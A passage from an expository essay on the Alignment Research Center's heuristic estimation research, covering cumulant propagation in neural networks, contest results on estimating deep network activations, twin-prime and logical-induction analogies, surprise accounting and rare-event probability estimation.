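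The formula does badly on the corner matrix because it corrects the same mistake twice. The matrix estimate is too high mainly because it includes products that use the 10 more than once, and either correction alone removes these products. The formula also fails the test of accuracy, because its errors do not average to zero over matrices of zeros and ones, or over any other natural distribution that Christiano and colleagues know of.

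Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They think its greatest limitation may be that the choice of *D* seems arbitrary. This is a reference class problem for expressions. The weights that gave −2.73 come from matrices whose entries are negative as often as positive, and the corner matrix is not typical of them. We could use only positive matrices, but we would still have to decide which ones and how common each should be. Christiano and colleagues still regard merging arguments as an open problem.

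More data would not help in either case study. For the pairings, the obstacle is the time needed to count the overlap. For the permanents, regression gave an impossible answer even with exact weights, so computing power alone does not provide a principled way to break ties.

### Choosing parts that do not overlap

Recent work at ARC mostly avoids having to merge arbitrary arguments. Gabriel Wu describes estimators that alternate between an exact step of a calculation and a simplification that keeps the result manageable. The choice of simplification incorporates the insights that separate arguments would have supplied. The method of Wu and colleagues for random networks similarly becomes more accurate by adding terms to a single expansion.

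Hilton and colleagues apply this approach to averages of random products, which include permanents and the proportion of switch settings that satisfy a random list of conditions. They multiply in one factor at a time and, after each step, keep only the parts of the result that matter most for the final average. They choose these parts to be orthogonal, meaning the average product of any two is zero. Because orthogonal parts don't overlap, G can add them.

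Permanents again show how much this matters. If every entry is randomly 1 or −1, the products in the permanent are uncorrelated, and Hilton and colleagues say that matching the accuracy of sampling is trivial. If the entries are randomly 0 or 1, the products are correlated, and their method is less accurate than sampling. For the random lists of conditions, the method is about as accurate as sampling or better, even though counting the solutions exactly is #P-hard. A hardness theorem is about the worst cases, so it does not rule out good estimates for typical ones.

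This gives some hope that G could merge typical arguments well even if the conjectures about exact merging are true. But Hilton and colleagues could find suitable orthogonal parts only for highly symmetric problems. Arguments about a trained network may overlap in irregular ways, and G would have to merge whichever arguments it received.

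## When added detail makes an estimate of network activations worse

Even an estimator that could merge any set of arguments might become less accurate as it received more of them. Christiano and colleagues considered requiring that a further valid argument never move G's estimate away from the truth, a property called monotonic improvement. They left it off their 2022 list because they expect even an ideal estimator to lack it.

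Their example is a sum of three numbers, *A*, *B* and *C*, each of which is either 1 or −1. With no other information, G should estimate the sum at 0. If someone proves that *A* is 1, G should raise its estimate to 1. But if *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. If the three numbers are unrelated, this happens in a quarter of cases. In the rest the proof reduces the error, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. The first proof about the twenty digits made the estimate worse through the same kind of bad luck.

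### Half a correction to the twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has a probability of about 0.0785 of being prime. The presumption of independence therefore gives an estimate of 0.0785² × 1,000,000, or about 6,162 twin prime pairs.

If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Taking this into account doubles the estimate.

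Accounting for divisibility by 3, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A random number is not divisible by 3 with probability 2/3, so if *x* and *x* + 2 were independent, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 4/9. But this happens only when *x* leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. We should therefore multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9), or 3/4. By the same reasoning, each larger prime *p* contributes a factor of 1 − 1/(*p* − 1)², which is only slightly below 1.

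| What the estimate allows for | Factor | Pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| Independence only | 1 | 6,162 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,324 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,243 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 1.41 | 8,665 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 1.32 | 8,136 |
| Actual count | 1.33 | 8,169 |

Parity is the most important single fact about these pairs, yet adding it alone increases the error from about 2,000 pairs to an overestimate of more than 4,100. Correcting only for the odd primes multiplies the original estimate by 0.66, which gives 4,068 pairs, too few by about 4,100. The original estimate was fairly accurate because it ignored two large effects that partly offset each other, so correcting for only one of them makes it worse.

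### How cumulant propagation works

Offsetting errors also occur in calculations about neural networks. Mean propagation and covariance propagation are the two simplest forms of cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

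Wu and colleagues choose a highest order, *K*, and then work through the network:

1. Start with the inputs, which are independent and follow bell curves with average 0 and variance 1.
2. Apply the layer's weights. This step introduces no new error, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from the cumulants of its terms.
3. Replace negative totals with zero. The exact result depends on the whole distribution, so the method uses a series built from the cumulants up to order *K* and drops the remaining terms.
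4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the averages at the end.

Suppose *K* is 2 and two neurons' totals each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5. If the totals follow bell curves, each neuron's output has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The covariance of the outputs is the sum of a series. The first term is the old covariance multiplied by each neuron's probability of being positive, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The next term adds 0.020, and the full series gives 0.145. Covariance propagation keeps only the first term. Dropping the later terms usually matters little in a wide network, because the covariance between two neurons in a layer of *n* is typically around 1/√*n*, and the second term depends on its square.

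Dropping the higher cumulants is another approximation. A neuron's output does not follow a bell curve, because it is often exactly zero. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so its totals are closer to bell curves, and the match improves as the layer gets wider.

It also matters which details the method gets right. For the variance of a single neuron, the first term of the series gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this gap does not shrink in wider networks. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such variances separately, and when *K* is odd they also track one overall total from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

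### Wide networks and deep networks

With the adjustments, the mean squared error at a fixed depth is at most proportional to 1/*n*^*K* in wide networks. Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions, and their experimental results with ordinary networks are consistent with it. Doubling the width should therefore halve the error when *K* is 1 and divide it by sixteen when *K* is 4.

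At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that track fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. This does not mean that they did worse than the simpler versions, because sampling also becomes more accurate with more arithmetic. In narrow networks, however, raising *K* sometimes increased the error itself, especially with many layers.

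Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most *c*(*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *c* depends only on *K*. If actual errors follow this pattern, raising the order *K* by one multiplies the error by *L*/*n* and by a constant that may be large. Added detail then helps in a network that is wide relative to its depth but can make the estimate worse in a narrow one. Sampling error does not grow with depth. When ARC announced its contest with AIcrowd, it acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows".

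### True covariances and a worse answer

Phase 1 of the contest used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) found that covariance propagation had a mean squared error of about 60 millionths on these networks. Henry's sampling method, which used the contest's full computing budget, had an error of 1.6 millionths.

The approximation at each layer is not to blame by itself. When Henry gave the last layer the true averages and covariances of the layer before it, the error was only 1.2 millionths. Henry then ran the calculation through all 32 layers, replacing one set of quantities with its true values at every layer:

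| Replaced with true values | Mean squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Averages | 1.6 |
| All covariances, including variances | 100 |
| Variances only | 180 |

Correcting the averages to their true values removed almost all of the error, while correcting the covariances increased it by two-thirds. The true values came from samples of at least 100 million inputs per network, so this is a test of where the error arises, not a practical method.

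Henry's explanation is that errors in the covariances partly cancel errors in the averages. A single neuron can show how this might happen. Its average output rises with both the average and the spread of its incoming total. Suppose the calculation has the average too high and the spread too low (the figures are invented):

| | Average of total | Standard deviation | Average output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
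| True values | 0 | 1 | 0.399 | |
| Both wrong | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.468 | 0.069 |
| Spread corrected | 0.2 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.108 |
| Average corrected | 0 | 0.9 | 0.359 | −0.040 |

The spread was too low, which partly offset the error from the average being too high. Correcting the spread removes that offset and exposes the full error from the average, just as correcting for parity exposed the effect of the odd primes. Correcting the average helps because its error was the larger of the two.

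A more refined correction also made the estimate worse. Edgeworth corrections adjust a bell-curve approximation for third- and fourth-order cumulants. When Henry used the true cumulants, these corrections reduced the error that a single layer adds to the averages from 2.7 to 0.015 millionths. But applying such corrections at every layer raised the final error from 63 to 88 millionths.

### When shrinkage backfires

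Shrinkage can also do harm in a long calculation. One of Henry's estimators runs 4,096 random inputs through the network to estimate some higher-order quantities, which it uses to correct covariance propagation. Noise in this small sample causes about half of the estimator's remaining error. Henry tried shrinking the noisy estimates, which reduced the variance of the final answer by 13 per cent but almost doubled its total error. The variance fell by 0.42 millionths, while the squared bias rose by 6.6 millionths, about 16 times as much.

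Henry's survey of contestants' reports, *A technique census of Phase 1*, includes a result that helps explain this. The contestant hyojun_kwon found that an error in the averages passes from one layer to the next at roughly its full size. If 32 layers each add the same small error, the total is 32 times that error, and the squared total is 1,024 times the square of one error. If the 32 errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the expected squared total is only 32 times the square of one error. A small consistent error can therefore do more damage than a larger random one.

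Shrinkage reduces noise but adds some bias, which is a bad tradeoff when a later calculation adds up the biases. The ratio of 16 is for one filter in one estimator, though, and could be quite different for other methods.

### What other contestants found

Several other results support parts of Henry's account. According to the census, amalgonim, which combined true averages with calculated variances, had an error of 1.37 millionths. Combining calculated averages with true variances gave an error of 70.7 millionths. This confirms that most of the error comes from the calculated averages, although it does not by itself show that other errors cancel it.

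In an update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, Henry (writing as jamesrahenry, 2026) reports a more direct test by the contestant trim_qewas. Putting the true variances into trim_qewas's estimator made the answer 8.5 times worse. Trim_qewas called a tuned estimator of this kind "a balanced system of cancelling errors". But tuning can create such a balance, because constants adjusted to make the final answer accurate will also offset other errors in the estimator. Henry's plain covariance propagation had no tuned constants, so it is better evidence that errors can cancel without anyone arranging it.

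If cancellation is the explanation, correcting both sets of quantities together should reduce the error. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) trained a program to carry averages, covariances and some third-order information through all 32 layers. The submitted program had an error of 15 millionths. According to jamesrahenry's update, the error fell to 0.81 millionths with true averages and covariances at every layer.

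The census traces several reports of harm from added detail to a wrong sign in the standard formula for the third-order correction. With the right sign and true cumulants, correcting only the final layer reduced the error about tenfold. Applying corrections throughout the network still made the estimate worse, so the sign error does not explain Henry's result.

Henry compiled both surveys and proposed the explanation, so the surveys are not a neutral review. But the measurements come from other people's estimators and are largely consistent with each other. Nobody has shown mathematically why errors in the covariances should offset errors in the averages.

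The benefit of higher orders also shrank with depth. The census reports that third-order terms improved accuracy 46-fold at a depth of 4 but only 1.3-fold at 32, where the calculation became unstable. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) found that covariance propagation consistently overestimates the final averages. Multiplying them all by about 0.992 cut the error to roughly a third. At this depth, this correction was as accurate as the full third-order calculation and used a five-hundredth of the computation.

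More detail could still help at depth 32. In Team Puffi's comparison on 30 networks, the fourth-order calculation had less than half the error of the third-order one. But the team's own method had about half the error of the full fourth-order calculation and used about a two-hundredth of the arithmetic. At each layer, it rebuilds the fourth-order terms from a summary of at most four patterns in the covariances, using constants fitted to other networks.

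### Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that variations on sampling had tended to do best in Phase 1, and that the organisers chose the new shape to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

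The change had the intended effect. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published a method that was tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Its errors fell as it tracked more:

| Highest-order terms included | Mean squared error (millionths) |
|---|---|
| Covariances | 3.93 |
| Third-order | 0.045 |
| Approximate fourth-order | 0.023 |

On the contest's score, which combines error with computing cost, the method was about 200 times better than sampling.

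Yet an incomplete correction could still make the estimate worse, as with the twin primes. Fourth-order terms affect a layer's outputs directly and also change the third-order terms that pass to later layers. Including only the direct effect raised the error from 0.042 to 0.092 millionths, while including both effects reduced it to about 0.022.

Phase 2 changed width and depth at once, so it cannot show which mattered. Henry had already varied them separately, comparing covariance propagation with sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. Sampling was already more accurate at 24 layers when the width was 64, but not until at least 48 layers when the width was 1,024. With the Phase 1 shape, the two methods were about equally accurate. Sampling did much better in Phase 1 itself because contestants could use the rest of their budget to draw more samples, whereas covariance propagation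 gives the same answer regardless of the remaining budget.

The evidence therefore supports adding detail in networks that are wide for their depth, and testing it carefully in others. All of these networks had random weights, so the figures of 24 and 48 layers may not carry over to trained ones.

### Why the theorem about finer information still holds

These results are consistent with the accuracy argument for narrower reference classes. The theorem behind that argument applies only to true conditional expectations, where each estimate is the actual average over all cases that share the given information. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that a narrower class will give a more accurate estimate in any single case.

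The twin primes are a single unlucky case. Consider pairs of primes that differ by any number from 1 to 6, rather than only by 2. If the gap is odd, there is almost never such a pair, as with consecutive numbers, so the correct factor is 0. The factors for each gap are:

| Gap | Independence only | With 2 | With 2 and 3 | Every prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
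| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.64 |
| Mean squared error over the six gaps | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.03 | |

Accounting for parity makes the estimate worse for gaps of 2 and 4, but improves it for the other four and cuts the average squared error by more than three-quarters. The average factor over all even gaps is 2, so that is the right estimate for someone who knows only that the gap is even. A gap of 2 happens to have fewer pairs than average.

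The results for neural networks are averages over many networks, so bad luck cannot explain them. The estimates are not true conditional expectations. Covariance propagation, when given the true covariances, computes the next layer as if those covariances and its own averages were both correct. But its averages tend to be wrong in a predictable way. A true conditional expectation would account for that tendency, so supplying the covariances could not make it less accurate on average. pscamillo's result shows the same fault. If multiplying every estimate by 0.992 reduces the error, the estimates are not self-accurate, and they fail the kind of test that error orthogonality provides for G.

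One way to add detail more safely is to adapt the regression method for merging arguments. We scale the change that a new detail would make to the estimate by whatever factor minimises the final error over many similar networks. The factor can be zero, so the average error over those networks cannot rise. A detail that helps only in combination with another will get a small factor until we include the other.

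Henry fitted the most successful corrections one layer at a time on 40 networks, using the flawed averages and covariances that the calculation produces instead of the true ones. On 56 networks that had played no part in the design, the corrections reduced the error from 75.5 to 8.1 millionths, which is still about five times the error of Henry's sampling method.

When Henry fitted more complicated corrections to 40 networks, the error on new networks rose from 5.2 to 6.4 millionths because that was too few to fit them well. With 96 networks, the simple and complicated corrections were equally accurate. A narrow reference class with few members can likewise provide too little data for a reliable estimate.

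The best factor also depends on which networks count as similar. Networks with random weights all come from one known distribution, so there are plenty to fit the factor on. For a trained network, Henry suggests using other stages of its training, other networks with the same architecture, or other versions fine-tuned from the same original. Each group could give a different factor, so fitting one requires choosing a reference class for the network.

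## When the narrowest reference class is the exact computation

The narrowest reference class for a trained network contains only that network. The best correction factor for this class makes the estimate exactly right, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing the true average. Similarly, the narrowest class for an input contains only that input. Because the network is deterministic, the "frequency" in that class is the network's output. Someone who always preferred the more specific class would have to run the network on every possible input, which is the calculation we wanted to avoid.

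### Data and computing time

Frequency theories also have classes with a single member, such as the class that contains only Flint. Reichenbach and Kyburg both see a lack of data as the obstacle to using such a class, and reasoning about dogs can't supply that data.

A network's weights determine its every output, so even the narrowest class has a perfectly reliable statistic, and Reichenbach's requirement of reliable statistics rules out no class. The accuracy argument gives no reason to stop narrowing either, because an exact output has no sampling error to offset the gain from a narrower class.

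The limit is computing time. A computer that runs a network 1,000 times a second can find the exact average over all 20-bit inputs in under 20 minutes. For 100-bit inputs, even a billion runs a second would take about 40 trillion years. We therefore need a bounded version of the specificity principle that limits how much detail to calculate and specifies what to conclude from an unfinished calculation.

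### Reasoning with an unfinished calculation

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation you haven't finished. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then in standard logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain about the digit, even if they have never calculated it.

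The statistician I. J. Good discussed this problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of consistency for reasoners with limited time. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967, under which the law need not hold until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Someone can then give the claim about π a probability of 0.1 until they work out the digit. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the law does not determine which probability to use in the meantime.

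One answer is to use the rate at which similar claims are true, which for distant digits of π seems to be one in ten. But deciding which claims are similar is the reference class problem again. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with it by imagining a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Computer programs trade at these prices while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Efficient programs here are those that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

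Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for larger and larger *n*. A program could sell a share each time and make an average profit of 10 cents, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Now suppose a quick test could pick out a subset of the digits, half of which were 7s. Another program could buy shares only for those digits, and their price would have to approach 50 cents. The narrower class therefore determines the price, but only if an efficient program can identify its members.

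A logical inductor can also reach the right answer long before a proof is available. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims to start trusting the rest, even when their proofs are far too long to verify. The paper contrasts this with a reasoner that gives every statement a probability of 0 and changes it to 1 when a proof appears. That reasoner eventually assigns probability 1 to every provable statement, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an estimate before the proof appears.

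Logical induction is still a poor guide to a particular network. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so it could be badly wrong about any one network. Christiano and colleagues add that a logical inductor learns by trusting methods that have done well so far, whereas G should base its estimates on arguments about the particular expression.

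### Keeping arguments short

The simplest way to stop G from doing the whole calculation is to limit the arguments it receives. When Christiano and colleagues require G to be accurate with respect to some predictor, they allow only arguments that G can process in polynomial time, relative to the time needed to compute the predictor. They impose this limit so that an argument cannot force G to compute the answer exactly.

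Such a limit works for large problems but means little for small ones. The best general methods for computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix take at least roughly 2*ⁿ* steps. For a 100 × 100 matrix, that is about 10³⁰ steps, so a limit of *n*³, or a million, clearly rules out the exact calculation. For a 10 × 10 matrix, 2*ⁿ* is 1,024 and *n*³ is 1,000, so the limit is about as long as the exact calculation. This seems acceptable, because there is little reason to estimate what we can easily compute. But "polynomial time" describes how a method's running time grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't determine how long to spend on one particular network.

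The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also limits the length of an explanation to roughly the size of the network. This rules out explaining a network with a million weights and 100 input bits by listing all its outputs. ARC sets the limit partly because it hopes to build the explanation while training the network, and partly because it believes that anything's structure can be described in about as much space as the thing itself, since having far more structure than that would be an "outrageous coincidence". The limit does not restrict how long an explanation takes to carry out. The instruction "run the network on every input and take the average" is very short but could take trillions of years to follow.

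### Comparing estimates at equal cost

The matching sampling principle limits time directly. Let *v* be the variance of the network's output over random inputs. If we average *n* random runs, the expected squared error is *v*/*n*. The principle holds that, with a suitable explanation and about as much computing time as *n* runs, a mechanistic estimator can achieve

average squared error ≤ *v*/*n*

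for every *n*. The average here is over randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC's example of a circuit with 100 input bits shows how detail should depend on the budget. Suppose that only the first 10 bits affect the output, which is 0 or 1, and that the outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits have no pattern. A good explanation identifies the 10 bits that matter but doesn't list the outputs. G then checks as many of the 1,024 settings as it has time for, and uses ½ for the rest. If each output is like the toss of a fair coin, the expected squared errors are:

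| Runs | Sampling | G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.00024 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

With a small budget, G relies almost entirely on the default of ½, which is much better than an estimate from ten random runs. With 512 runs, it combines exact outputs with the default, and its expected error is a quarter of sampling's. With 1,024 runs, it finishes the exact calculation. The most specific answer is therefore the right one to use once G has enough runs to compute it. Until then, G uses the default for whatever it has not checked.

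The principle is a conjecture (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*), based on the intuition that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold because it implies that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. If we knew how training had produced the two networks, we could make the estimate by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

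Most of the evidence so far comes from random problems, such as the wide networks of fixed depth that Wu and colleagues' proof covers. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or in a narrow network as the required accuracy increases. For trained networks, ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on two-layer networks with only one trained layer.

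The comparison with sampling also leaves out the time it takes to find the explanation. ARC has a second version of the principle, which requires that finding the explanation take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor. If it took exactly as long, the two together would take twice as long as training alone. This version is more useful, since an explanation that takes longer to find than the exact answer would save no time.

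### Charging for detail

Another approach is to let explanations be as detailed as we like but charge for each detail. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a method that measures both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one fair coin toss landing heads is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The rule is

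total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

and the best explanation has the lowest total.

The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, that turns out to output TRUE for all 256 combinations. The circuit has two halves, which use the same eight inputs. Each half is a tree of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate joins the two. Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Someone can then point out three features of the circuit, one after another:

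| Features pointed out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first feature takes one bit to specify, because the final gate could have been AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE output now has a surprise of only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and shows that the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 0.78. The last feature takes seven bits and shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so exactly one of them is TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

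A list of all 256 outputs would also explain everything, but it would take 256 bits. Under surprise accounting, the 23-bit explanation is therefore better than the list, although both are completely accurate. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no shorter explanation than a list, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that a list is then good enough.

The third row shows how we could stop too early, because the value of one detail can depend on another we haven't added yet, as with the twin primes. Specifying the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and by itself saves only slightly more than that, but the pattern and the last feature together reduce the total by more than 84 bits.

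To decide when to stop, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The person who designed this circuit chose one half at random and made the other half its opposite, so there was no further structure to find. For a trained network, we would have to work out how strongly training selected for the behaviour, which is much harder.

The bit counts also depend on a reference class. The one bit assigned to the final gate assumes that every gate is either AND or OR, with equal probability. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if the designer had picked from all of them at random, identifying this one would take four bits. There is no agreed way to choose the class of circuits for comparison. The bit counts also measure only how many things just happened to work out, and leave out how long G needs to use the explanation. Surprise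 accounting is therefore a good way to judge whether a detail explains anything, but it needs a separate limit on time.

### What cheap detail can do for rare events

The case for bounded detail is strongest when exact outputs take a lot of computation to get and structure takes little to find. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. As ARC points out, estimating this by counting disasters would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately with about three million runs in total.

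Wu and colleagues tested whether cumulant propagation gives a similar advantage on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They changed the last activation function so that it output 1 when a neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of a rare event. Their method tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs.

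With that many runs, sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000, the mechanistic method had a relative error of under 30 per cent. A sample of 5,695 random runs would miss such an event about 99 per cent of the time, and if the event occurred once, the estimate would be 100 times too high. Sampling would need more than six million runs, about 1,100 times the computation, to reduce its relative error to 30 per cent. The mechanistic method still beat sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

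Each random run gives the most specific information possible about only one input, while the cumulants describe all the inputs much more coarsely. For a rare event, a rough description of every input can be far more useful than an exact description of a few thousand.

These networks had random weights, and results for trained networks are less encouraging. Hilton describes experiments on language models with one to four layers, where the rare event was a particular token (a word or part of a word) being the model's top prediction for the next token. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The researchers' best method based on the model's internals split each final-layer result into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It then combined every first part with every second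 part, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations.

That method beat simple random sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the oversampling. The method looked only at the last layer, so the comparison is not a fair test of what a full explanation could do. But it does show that beating simple random sampling is a low standard for rare events in trained networks.

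### Whether every budget is arbitrary

One objection to all these rules is that they make the answer depend on a budget that nothing about the network determines. Two people with the same network and the same explanation could reach different estimates just because one has a faster computer.

This is true, but it is no worse than with data. Two doctors can reasonably give the same patient different probabilities if only one of them has seen an X-ray, and the other can order one. Likewise, someone with a slow computer can wait longer or accept a rougher estimate. The matching sampling principle also does not require choosing a budget, because it compares G with sampling at every budget.

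Anyone who has to act on an estimate still needs a particular budget, and the stakes can supply one. Suppose each run costs *c*, and an estimate with squared error *e* leads to losses of *Le*. The total cost of *n* random runs is

*Lv*/*n* + *cn*,

which is lowest when *n* = √(*Lv*/*c*). If *v* is 0.25, *L* is £1,000,000 and each run costs one penny, the best number of runs is 5,000. The expected loss from error is then £50 and the runs cost another £50. The choice does not have to be precise. With 3,500 runs, 30 per cent too few, the total is about £106 instead of £100.

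The calculation is easy for sampling because we know its error falls in proportion to 1/*n*. We usually don't know how much a further heuristic argument will help. In the networks from the AIcrowd contest, for example, third-order terms helped much less at greater depth. Someone deciding whether to calculate those terms for a new network would have to rely on results from similar networks, which again means choosing a reference class. They can reduce the risk by using part of the budget for random runs as a check, unless the event is too rare to show up in them.
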